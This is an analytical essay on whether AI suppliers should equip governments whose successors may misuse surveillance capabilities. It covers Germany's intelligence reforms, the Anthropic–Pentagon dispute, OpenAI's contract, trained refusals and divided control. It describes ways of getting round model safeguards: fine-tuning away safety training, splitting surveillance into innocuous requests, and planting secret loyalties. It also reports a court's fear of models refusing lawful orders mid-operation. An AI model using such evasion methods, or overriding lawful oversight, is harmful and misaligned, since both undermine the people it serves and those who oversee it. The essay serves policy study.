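Stefan Möller, an AfD member of the Bundestag, said the end of unanimity showed a growing willingness to change the rules after losing an election and called it disrespectful to voters, according to taz's *Wegen drohender AfD-Blockade*. His colleague Christian Wirth called the NADIS clause a "Lex AfD", a law aimed at one party, and a weapon against the agencies of any state whose government was politically unwelcome, according to F-News' *Geheimdienstreform*. Before the clause existed, Kramer had told reporters that graded access was ordinary risk management to protect lives and secrets, not a political sanction.

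Both descriptions are partly right. The clause names no party, sets a condition about security and normally needs the agreement of most states, so on paper it would apply equally to a state governed by the Left or the CDU. Voters in Saxony-Anhalt can still have the government they elect, with full control of its own police. But the coalition wrote the clause in response to one election result, as Reuters' *Bundestag beschließt "Jahrhundertreform" der Geheimdienste* (2026) shows, and the office that applies it answers to a federal minister from a rival party. Möller is also right that the ministers dropped a rule they had kept for seventy years only when somebody they distrusted was about to benefit from it.

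Later governments also inherit the clause itself. A future federal interior minister from the AfD could invoke an emergency and shut a hostile state out of the shared database, at least until the other states or a court objected. Wirth's warning about politically unwelcome governments would then apply to his own side. The drafters of the emergency power should have considered that such a minister could use it.

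The AfD also regards the Verfassungsschutz as an instrument that the established parties misuse against the opposition, and others expect to make the same charge against an AfD government. In its questions about Palantir, which led to the reply mentioned above, the party asked the federal government whether such software processes party membership or data on politicians' spouses and children. The government refused to answer even in classified form. That refusal gives an opposition party some reason for suspicion, whether or not the software processes such data.

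In March 2024 Saxony-Anhalt's AfD voted to rename the state's domestic intelligence service and let it act only on concrete suspicion of crime, according to Mitteldeutsche Zeitung's *So will Sachsen-Anhalts AfD den Verfassungsschutz zurechtstutzen*. Siegmund said in August 2026 that he was considering abolishing the service, though opinions in the party differed. In the Bundestag the AfD voted against the November reform, and its MP Jochen Haug said Germany must never again have a secret police.

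Taken at face value, the AfD's plan would remove part of an inherited capability. Requiring suspicion of a crime would protect left-wing activists as well as AfD members, and a government that intended misuse would prefer to keep the service and use it against other targets. But the plan would also end surveillance of the party itself and stop the service's annual reports, which are one of the few ways outsiders learn what it does. The police would keep their own records under the same minister. The useful test would therefore be whether an AfD minister required suspicion of a crime for every agency and every target.

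Opposition parties also inherit safeguards. In the autumn two AfD members joined the small parliamentary body that supervises the state's intelligence service. Manns and Schwab (2026), in *Vertrauen auf Zeit*, find little legally wrong with their election, though the two now oversee an agency that classes their own state party as extremist. The AfD can also use the mechanisms the previous parliament had used to try to keep it out of that body. In April 2026 that parliament had changed its rules to protect democratic institutions against extremists, with votes from the CDU to the Left, as Mayer reports in *Sachsen-Anhalt*. The value of safeguards that a majority can use against a minority depends on how well their drafters predict who will hold the majority.

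### The timing problem

A system is removed only if someone in office wants it gone, and the government most likely to misuse it is the least likely to want that. Past removals therefore make withdrawal look more dependable than it is. Suppose 100 governments each inherit a surveillance system, and five of them would misuse it. If 20 of the other 95 dismantle theirs and none of the five does, the overall removal rate is 20%, but the rate among the five is zero. A value of *w*, the chance of withdrawal, taken from Britain or the United States would therefore be far too high for governments likely to misuse a system.

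A government that misuses AI capabilities might still remove some of them. New rulers have good reason to dismantle tools that were used to watch them, but also to keep any they can use to watch others, as Iran's revolutionaries kept some of the Shah's intelligence officers.

The receiving government could act earlier, but it trusts itself, is using the system, and would have to admit that it may lose to a bad successor. Germany had plenty of warning, since polls had put the AfD well ahead for months and an SPD politician had suggested in 2025 that an AfD-run state should lose access to important information. According to watson, people in the conservative parties said after the vote that they had held back because Saxony-Anhalt's own CDU-led government had asked them to. The Green politician Konstantin von Notz called the federal inaction a glaring failure, as dts Nachrichtenagentur (2026)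 reports in *Grüne kritisieren Untätigkeit bei Schutz der Geheimdienste*. Precautions would have looked like a verdict on voters if taken before the election, and they looked like a punishment after it.

The Bundestag passed its clause about ten weeks after the election, and it had time to do so only by luck. The new state parliament first met on 6 October, and with three more seats the AfD could have elected Siegmund that month, well before the federal vote. The clause takes effect only on 31 December, so if Siegmund wins on 8 December, his interior minister will have access to the shared system under the old rules for about three weeks, except for any data the other services choose not to enter.

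Courts depend less on the electoral calendar, but they are slow. Hesse's police began using their platform in 2017, the complaint reached the constitutional court in 2019 and the ruling came in 2023. A government could serve most of a term between complaint and judgment. Inquiries such as Poland's come even later, after the people responsible have lost office, and can punish misuse but not prevent it.

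Receiving governments, meanwhile, keep adding to the capabilities they will hand to their successors. The reform that contained the NADIS clause also gave the federal services powers to compare biometric data, use AI and act covertly against threats. Clara Bünger of the Left accused the coalition of offering the AfD a turnkey surveillance state, according to taz's *BND und Verfassungsschutz*. In Deutschlandfunk's *Sicherheitsbehörden* (2026), her party colleague Krampe applied the warning to a possible AfD government in Saxony-Anhalt.

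That overstates the immediate danger, because the new powers belong to federal agencies, which a state government wouldn't control but a future federal government would. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, replied that Germany's secret services are now the most tightly supervised in its history, and the reform does strengthen an independent oversight council. It is unclear whether that council would withstand a government determined to replace its members.

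Thuringia shows how hard it is for a government to apply the lesson to itself. Its interior minister, Maier, was among the first to demand partitions against an AfD government in a neighbouring state, but his own government's draft police law would allow automated analysis of joined records. The AfD was polling at 39% in Thuringia. Digitalcourage (2026), a digital rights group, told the state parliament in May not to create powers that an AfD-led government could misuse, for example to identify people from holiday photographs on Instagram. If the police received these powers in 2026, they would have about three years to connect their records before the next state election, due in 2029.

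## Limits written to bind later governments

A government that wants a capability but distrusts its possible successors can attach limits to it. Such a limit protects people only if it lasts as long as the capability and a later government can't remove it alone. A supplier can also write a limit into its contract or train it into the model. A legislature can divide control of a system so that misusing it requires the cooperation of people who answer to different authorities.

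### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic's contract terms with American defence agencies had already been through one change of government, from President Biden to President Trump. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They were otherwise fairly generous, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Trump administration signed its own agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, while both bans were in place.

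That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Amodei defended the two exceptions on different grounds. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet be trusted to run lethal weapons without human control, an objection that better models might one day remove. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things "existing law was not written to address". *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers of the blog, describes the main gap in the law. American agencies may buy most kinds of personal data from companies and search it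 as they like. A model could read all of it and give each citizen a score for presumed loyalty.

A clause that allows any lawful use adds no limits beyond the law, so if a later government loosens the law, the supplier's permission widens too. Leaving these limits to elected lawmakers is a respectable position, but some of the rules are easier to change than a statute. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, for example, is a Pentagon directive that a defence secretary can rewrite without asking Congress. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define "appropriate".

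Suppliers who want firmer limits can tie their terms to the law as it stood at signing, or ban particular uses even if the law allows them.

| Clause | What happens if a later government loosens the law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | The permission widens at once | It adds nothing to the law |
| Law as it stood at signing | The old standard applies, if a court accepts the clause | It keeps the gaps in the old law |
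| Ban on named uses | The ban still applies | The customer can refuse it or buy elsewhere |

Anthropic's exceptions were bans on named uses. OpenAI, which took over much of the work, says its contract fixed the law at signing.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company's contract with the US defence department refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so the present standards would still apply if the government changed the law. The contract wording on the same page is less clear. It lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law" and forbids independent control of weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department drops that requirement from its policy, the contract's ban appears to lapse too.

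Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the contract's wording doesn't freeze the law. American courts normally judge an act by the law in force when it is performed, not when the contract was signed. Lawyers who want the older law to govern add a "freezing clause", mostly in international investment agreements, and OpenAI's published excerpts contain none.

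The closest precedent for such limits is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished those rules. The banks' contracts required them to obey "all applicable statutes", and the Supreme Court read this as including statutes passed later. The government remained free to change the law, but it had to compensate the banks for breaking its promise.

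Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing. That would help in court only if the department had understood the words the same way. The contract also cites the weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this version still governs. But the date appears in the sentence about testing, not in the one about human control.

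Howard and Versweyveld also argue that the government can't sign away its power to legislate. That objection is weaker against a ban on named uses, because a department that promises not to use one company's model for surveillance leaves Congress free to authorise surveillance with another tool. Government offices routinely accept software licences that forbid uses the law allows.

OpenAI moved towards such a ban on 2 March, when it and the department added a sentence saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment covers personal data bought from companies, which fills the gap that worried Anthropic. But it opens with "consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance, so a judge could read the new sentence as either forbidding or allowing searches of Americans' messages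 that agencies gather while targeting foreigners.

According to OpenAI, the department already considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. If so, the amendment will add no restriction unless the law changes. A later government that changed the law to allow such surveillance would have a reason to want that language removed.

#### Enforcement and renewal

OpenAI has better means of enforcing its limits than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, it controls the filters and monitoring software around them, and its own security-cleared staff work with the department. It says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Anthropic's bans were clearer, but the company could not detect or prevent breaches on the Pentagon's networks.

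However, OpenAI hasn't shown that it is allowed to use its filters to block lawful uses that cross its red lines. A reader-written post on Astral Codex Ten asks who decides whether a use is unlawful, and what recourse OpenAI has if the department disagrees. If the department decides, the limit depends on the judgement of the body it is meant to restrain. The post also argues that a cloud-only service may not rule out autonomous weapons, since a model could steer a drone from a distance as human pilots do.

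A later government can escape terms it dislikes in several ways. Most American government contracts let the government end them whenever it chooses. It can also ask for new terms, as the Pentagon did only months into a two-year agreement with Anthropic. OpenAI's contract doesn't cover the NSA or the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies, but a later government could offer the company a separate contract for those agencies with different limits.

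A government can also threaten to force a company to comply. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing industry, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. He never tested whether the act gave him that power.

Even ordinary contract renewals would make a limit less likely to survive over time. Suppose a contract is renewed every two years and the limit has an 80% chance of surviving each renewal. The limit has a 64% chance of lasting one four-year term and about an 11% chance of lasting five terms. If the state's ability to do the same work has a 90% chance of surviving each term, as in the earlier example, it has a 59% chance of lasting five terms. The limit is also most likely to fail when the government negotiating the renewal is inclined to misuse the capability.

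### Limits trained into the model

A limit trained into a model doesn't have to be renewed. The developer first writes a document, often called a model specification, that describes how the model should behave. It then assembles many requests, including some the model should turn down, and people or other models grade the answers against the document. Training adjusts the weights to make well-graded answers more likely. The tendency to refuse becomes part of the weights, so it works even on a network the developer can't see. A filter, by contrast, is separate software that whoever runs the system can switch off.

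In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose using this method to make AI agents obey the law. They argue that an agent should be loyal to the people it works for but refuse to break the law for them. They call an agent that serves its master without regard to law an "AI henchman." They think the rule matters most in high-stakes settings such as government, and would start with core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

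Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating statutes into code, which works for speed limits but badly for a word like "reasonable". O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that current models can read a statute in ordinary language and reason about it. If an official ordered an agent to fetch the tax files of the president's critics, the agent could find the confidentiality law, check whether any exception applied, and refuse if none did. O'Keefe and his co-authors would put the legal duty on the agent itself, much as the law already puts duties on companies. They compare this with the invention of corporate personhood, though an agent could have duties without a person's rights.

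Forethought, whose report on AI-enabled coups is discussed above, recommends similar rules. Models should follow the law and refuse to help anyone stage a coup or give a later model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person. Forethought also recommends that several independent teams attack each model before release to test these refusals.

#### Which law the model follows

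If a law-following model obeys whatever law is in force, a later majority can authorise surveillance of its critics and the model will help, just as it would under an "any lawful use" contract. If it instead obeys the law as it stood when it was trained, it will defy valid statutes that an elected parliament has passed since. It would also be less useful for ordinary work, because it would apply outdated rules such as old tax rates.

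A compromise would have the model generally follow current law but keep a short list of fixed refusals, which might include helping to cancel an election or compiling lists of people by political opinion. These refusals would stop some steps that a government could make legal if it controlled the legislature. But if the developer writes the list, a private company will have set a few limits that later voters cannot change.

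A model on an isolated network also learns about new laws only from the officials who run it, and they could show it a forged decree. A secure feed of published statutes would help against forgery, but not against a dispute over what a real statute means. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's lawyers concluded that he could order the bulk collection of phone and internet records without warrants, and many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over it. A model that deferred to the president's lawyers would have taken part, but one that judged for itself would sometimes overrule them wrongly. Judges disagreed about the transfer of taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers in 2025, and no training could have enabled a model to know in advance which of them was right.

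Much surveillance also looks harmless one step at a time. A press office might reasonably want to know whether a letter criticises the minister, or which letters came from the same town. An official who splits the job into requests like these may never trigger a refusal. An agent that carries out the whole job would have more evidence of its purpose, so trained limits should work better on agents than on models that answer single questions.

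#### Special versions and replacements

Governments often get their own versions of a model for good reasons, such as analysts who study weapons and terrorism needing a model that will discuss both. But each special version also gives the government a chance to ask for fewer refusals, often under a secret contract, and outsiders would struggle to learn whether the refusal to spy on the opposition had also been removed.

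A state that holds usable weights can remove a model's refusals itself. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), used OpenAI's own retraining service to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a company can screen what customers send to such a service, but it can't screen what a state does on its own machines. Encrypting the weights is a better protection, because if a state can run a model but can't read or change its weights, the refusals last as long as that copy does.

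Suppliers' refusals still don't last as long as the capability, because the state can install another model, as the Pentagon did. If eight suppliers each had an independent 90% chance of keeping the same refusal, the chance that all eight kept it would be only 43%, and a government needs just one supplier that drops it. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore want to rely partly on legal requirements. A statute could forbid agencies to use any agent that hasn't passed a test of lawful behaviour, whoever made it. Repealing it would take a public vote in the legislature, which is harder to hide than a change of model.

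### When a lasting limit becomes a security risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, rather than just buying elsewhere. It did so under two laws, one of which Congress wrote with sabotage by hostile suppliers in mind. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether a supplier's insistence on limits can justify such an exclusion.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know it won't refuse halfway through, because people may die if it does. Soldiers already have to obey the law, and Congress and the courts supervise them, so officials saw no reason for a company to add its own rules. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its bans. No capable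 military would accept that requirement during a battle.

Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. Another argument is democratic: voters elect a new government partly to change what the last one did, and limits that a supplier agreed with the old government can hinder those changes.

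On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic. The statute in her case covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or maliciously introduce an unwanted function, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do either. The department had given the company a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month check while the two bans were in force. It had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude because Claude was essential to national security, then declared the company a danger a few days later. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

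On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled on the other statute and upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority read this statute as allowing exclusion when the department reasonably feared the model would fail it, even without hostile intent. The majority relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. It held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy, and that refusing an essential term is a lawful ground for exclusion.

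Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the May hearing, he had worried that the model might not work as the government wanted. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that his colleague Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

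Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this statute also required malice. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". A supplier who announces a limit before the customer signs is not much like a saboteur, and a customer who dislikes the limit can decline the contract.

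The majority's fear of a sudden shutdown doesn't fit Anthropic's two bans very well, because they were promises in a contract and nothing in the model enforced them. The refusals that Katsas described would come from training, and the department can test for those before it installs a model, as it already did with each new version of Claude. Tests can't cover every situation a war might produce, but this is true of every supplier's model, as Lin pointed out and the government conceded.

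The ruling could apply more directly to limits trained into a model than to contract terms. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions", according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He meant functions that the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. A model trained to refuse unconstitutional orders would fit that description whenever it refused an order the department believed was legal. So trained limits, the kind most likely to survive a change of government, also give the new government its best reason to exclude the supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the reasoning could extend well beyond AI, for example to a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer for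 not paying its bills.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two statutes are worded differently, so both readings could stand, although the courts also disagree about why the department acted. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only protect it from punishment. Neither court suggested that the Pentagon had to keep a supplier whose limits it rejected, so a supplier that holds to its terms has to be willing to lose the customer.

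### Dividing control

Limits that a supplier sets alone last only as long as the customer tolerates them. Forethought's other proposed safeguards would spread control among people whom a single leader can't all dismiss. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, forbid the use of government AI for partisan ends, and make sure that no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. It also wants technical experts in the legislature as well as the executive, and wants developers to share their strongest systems with several independent parties so that no small group has sole access.

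Buying from several suppliers protects against a company that has planted a secret loyalty in its models, because the loyalty would affect only part of the force. It protects less well against a president, since one commander can give orders to models from all five companies. It also weakens each supplier's own limits, as the Pentagon's move to several models did after its dispute with Anthropic. A government can avoid weakening limits this way by applying the same minimum limits to every supplier, but those limits then have to come from law.

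Legislatures and courts are obvious candidates for shared access. A parliamentary committee checking whether the police have searched for opposition politicians may face millions of log entries, too many for a few staff to read. With a capable model of its own, it could check them all. In parliamentary systems the governing party normally controls the committee, so the opposition would need a right of access that the majority couldn't vote away at its first sitting.

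Such checks depend on accurate logs. A system can make tampering detectable by giving each log entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code, so that altering an old entry changes every later code. If the agency sends the latest code to a court each day, it can't secretly change the record of last month's searches, because the codes would no longer match. The court has to hold only the codes, not the secret records. The method can't record a search that somebody ran on another system, and it can't stop an agency from turning the log off, though doing so would leave a dated gap.

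The table assumes a presidential system like the American one, where the executive can't pass laws by itself.

| Safeguard | Could a later executive cancel it alone? |
|---|---|
| Several suppliers, by department policy | Yes |
| Several suppliers, by statute | No, but it can give the sensitive work to the most compliant one |
| Usage limits in a contract | Yes, by ending the contract or refusing the terms |
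| Limits enforced on a supplier's own servers | It can't remove them, but it can change supplier |
| A cap on how much military AI one person directs | Yes, unless it is in a statute, and a president may dispute even that |
| A watchdog inside the executive | Often, by dismissing its members |
| A legislature's or court's own AI access | No, as long as it controls its own budget and systems |
| Log codes already sent to a court | No |
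| Logging of future searches | Yes, unless a statute requires it |

Forethought is too optimistic about watchdogs inside the executive when it lists government oversight among the safeguards a leader can't remove alone. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had exposed how little the NSA's phone records programme achieved, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. A congressional committee is harder to dismiss, but it depends on agencies answering its questions.

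How long a statutory limit lasts depends on who can repeal it. An American president can veto a new limit but can't repeal an old one without Congress, so a limit passed early has an advantage over one proposed after a bad election. A British government with a majority can repeal almost any limit in a single Act, because no parliament can bind its successors. In Germany, the standards that the Constitutional Court set for police data analysis in 2023 rest on the constitution, and amending it takes two thirds of both chambers. Those standards also depend on the court's independence, because a government that can choose its own judges could get them overturned without an amendment.

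## Whether the argument is a reason not to supply a democratic government

Contract terms, trained refusals and statutes reduce the danger from a later government, but none removes it, so a cautious supplier might refuse to sell. The argument's four premises don't justify that refusal by themselves, because they establish only that a sale carries some risk from governments not yet in office. A supplier that refuses because of that risk also assumes that refusing would lower it, that the choice belongs to a company, that AI differs from the other things a democracy passes on, and that refusing wouldn't do greater harm. Critics challenged all four assumptions, many of them during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

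### Whether somebody else would fill the gap

The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* predicted that the dispute would end with the government using another AI system, and cited Google as a precedent. Google pulled out of Project Maven, which analysed drone footage at the time, after thousands of its employees protested in 2018 (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). Other contractors continued the project, which became Palantir's targeting platform, and by May 2026 Google had agreed to supply AI for classified systems.

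Claude's removal followed the same pattern. In February 2026 it was the only model on the military's classified systems, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. Rivals signed agreements within days, and the switch took about seven months.

The objection concerns the supplier's marginal effect. For misuse, this is the chance that a misusing government inherits a working capability if the supplier sells, minus the chance if it refuses. The following illustrative figures reuse the earlier five-term calculation, with a 5% chance per term of a misusing government. Suppose the capability has a 70% chance of surviving each term under the supplier's own limits, and a 90% chance if a rival sells a version without limits. Suppose also that if the supplier refuses, there is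 an 80% chance that a rival sells instead.

| Supplier's choice | Chance that a misusing government inherits the capability |
|---|---|
| Sell with limits that work | 9.1% |
| Refuse, with an 80% chance that a rival sells without limits | 13.5% |
| Sell without limits | 16.9% |

Here selling with limits is better than refusing to sell, and remains so as long as the chance of replacement is above about 54%. But refusing is better than selling without limits. So the objection is a reason for a supplier to stay in the market while the customer accepts its terms, but not to drop those terms when the customer rejects them, as Anthropic's customer did.

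If a rival would deliver the same product, refusing to sell prevents little harm, but selling also does little good. The objection therefore doesn't support the further claim, which people often make, that the supplier may as well sell. An 80% chance of replacement reduces the supplier's effect on both the harm and the benefit by 80%, so whichever was larger is still larger, and the main thing the supplier is certain to gain from selling is the revenue.

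Refusing can also delay a government's access to the capability. A seven-month delay makes almost no difference over five terms of office, but it could matter a great deal if a government already inclined to misuse the capability wants it before the next election.

A refusal may also change what other suppliers do. Suppose four rivals could each fill the gap and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing. The supplier's own refusal keeps the capability from the state only if all four rivals also refuse, which happens about 6% of the time. If its example raised each rival's chance of refusing to 70%, that figure would be about 24%. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel praises Anthropic for this reason. He argues that once mass surveillance is technically possible, the main protection left is a shared expectation that the government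 won't do it, and that refusals help set that expectation.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether other companies would follow Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI said publicly that it shared Anthropic's limits, and later tightened its contract. Harris and Cho report that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban, while some users reportedly deleted ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, and by May the company's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, so other companies could see that it could afford to refuse. But someone involved in the negotiations told Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three companies, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic probably also discouraged others from refusing.

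Patel concedes that even a united front of leading companies would not hold for long. He expects open models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028, and a government could then run one itself. The open models of 2026 are probably already good enough to sort letters and messages. A company's refusal therefore protects people mainly where a task still needs a leading model or scarce engineers.

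A government that is refused might also take the technology. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned that an industry that threatened white-collar jobs and refused the military would end up nationalised, according to Fortune (2026). Nationalisation would be bad by the argument's own standard, since a later government would inherit the model and the means to make new ones. But Patel notes that a government with half a dozen willing sellers has little excuse for seizing one company's property. The warning is therefore most plausible when the company that refuses is hard to replace, which is also when refusing protects people most.

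Some people reject this kind of accounting altogether. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job in a weapons laboratory. If George declines, a keener chemist will take it. Williams thought that adding up outcomes ignores George's special responsibility for what he himself does. An engineer is entitled to refuse to build a surveillance system for the same reason, but the refusal doesn't make anyone safer if somebody else builds one.

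### Who is entitled to decide

Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, argued that a defence company should sell to whomever the elected government tells it to. He said any other position gives executives control over foreign policy and amounts to "corporatocracy". Angelo reports that Luckey would apply this whoever is in the White House. *Anthropic and the DoW* quotes Jeremy Lewin, a US under secretary of state, as writing that technology deeply embedded in the military must be "under the exclusive control" of elected and appointed leaders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we have to trust in the democratic process" and that it was bad for society when companies stopped working for a government because they disliked its leaders.

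These statements combine two claims. One is that a company shouldn't supervise how an army uses what it has bought. Luckey's best example, as Wiblin (2026) presents it, is a term that sounds beyond dispute, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians. Somebody has to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and the term gives the company a say in both. Even Anthropic's defenders accept part of this. Patel says that as defence secretary he would probably have rejected Anthropic's terms. He imagines that Elon Musk could cancel a future Democratic administration's satellite service if he judged that Congress hadn't authorised a war. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

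The other claim, that a company may not decline to sell, is much weaker. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that usage restrictions are extremely common and that a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) calls this part of the dispute normal market give and take. Wiblin adds that a state that compels people to work on projects they oppose is behaving like a dictatorship. A flat refusal is thus easier to defend on democratic grounds than a sale with conditions, because the company takes no part in decisions about use. The only exception is when the company is the sole possible supplier, because its refusal then determines what the state can have.

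Altman doesn't defer completely. He pledged that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). A rule of deferring to elected governments must also specify which ones. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* notes that OpenAI operates in all but seven countries, and their governments will sometimes want opposite things. A company that follows the rule consistently will also defer to whichever government comes next, as Palantir's British head said his firm would.

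A further reply, drawn from the argument about later governments, is that today's voters can't consent for people who will live under a different government. An election authorises a government for a few years, and the capability may last for decades. Thomas Jefferson made a general version of this point in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison answered that no state could work that way, and that each generation also inherits benefits, such as roads and independence, for which it may fairly owe something.

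Madison's answer considerably weakens the reply. Every lasting public decision binds people who had no vote on it, and later voters choose the later government. If they elect a party that promises to use inherited records for deportations, they have consented to that use in the ordinary democratic sense, even if others strongly object. The reply still holds when a government uses the capability to stop people from voting it out, because voters then have no chance to approve or reject the result.

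Even there, the reply suggests that the decision needs wider agreement than a single administration can provide, not that a company should make it, since a company has no mandate from future voters either. Gruber (2026), who reads a column by the technology analyst Ben Thompson as a case against corporatocracy, complains that Congress was absent from the dispute. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual barriers that would restrain a less scrupulous successor. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll can't replace legislation, but it makes it harder to claim that such restrictions defy the public.

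A company can therefore decline to sell without usurping anyone's authority, but any conditions it places on a sale need a better reason than its dislike of the government. Conditions that protect later voters' ability to change their government are the easiest to justify, since democratic consent depends on that ability.

### Whether it proves too much

Armies, police forces and tax offices also outlast the governments that build them, and later governments have inherited and misused all three. According to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026), private companies sold the American military radar, jet engines and GPS equipment without keeping a veto over how it was used. If the chance of a bad successor were enough to justify refusing, nobody could equip a democracy with anything, and democracies would be unable to defend themselves against aggressive neighbours.

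Democracies have applied the argument to armies without giving them up. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament must pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years. The US Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. The drafters had seen kings turn soldiers on their subjects and wanted each new legislature to decide again. So a supplier who accepts the argument can still provide a dangerous capability, under a permission that expires.

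Supporters of the argument also have to show why AI is worse than older government tools such as filing cabinets. They usually point to its scale, the lower cost of watching each person, and the smaller number of people a government needs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) made the last point, warning that an ever smaller group could control a population "without the need to enlist millions of citizens" as willing functionaries.

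Patel estimates what it would cost to have AI watch every security camera in the United States. He counts 100 million cameras and supposes that a cheap open model reads one frame from each every ten seconds. At 1,000 tokens (the small chunks in which models process data) per frame and ten cents per million tokens, that costs about $315 per camera per year, or roughly $30 billion a year in total, about $90 per resident. Watching every feed with human staff would take more than 400 million full-time employees, which exceeds the country's population, because a camera runs for 8,760 hours a year and a full-time employee works about 2,000. Even if each employee followed 50 screens, it would take nearly nine million.

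Patel's estimate covers only the cost of reading the footage. Shops and households own most of the cameras, many of which are not connected to any network the government can reach, and someone would have to store the results and match them to names. Patel also expects the cost to fall tenfold every year, which past price falls don't guarantee. Even if the full cost were five times his figure, though, a rich state could afford it.

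One test for any tool is whether it would let a government that misuses it watch or coerce many more people for the same money, or do so with far fewer willing staff. Software that forecasts demand for hospital beds would not, and neither would programs that predict when a helicopter needs new parts, translate leaflets or guide an interceptor towards a missile. A bad government that inherits them gets slightly more efficient hospitals and better defences. For these uses, the objection that AI is an ordinary tool of the state is right.

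Some tools without any AI meet the description, such as a register that links every resident's address, tax and medical records, so whether something counts as AI is a poor guide to the danger. The same general-purpose model can summarise discharge letters for a hospital or private letters for a security service, so the test has to apply to the whole capability.

Patel compares AI to industrialisation rather than to nuclear weapons because AI has thousands of uses. When factories began to make new weapons, free societies banned or regulated particular uses rather than taking over every factory. He uses the comparison to argue against people who want the state to control AI companies, but it applies equally to a supplier that refuses all work for the state.

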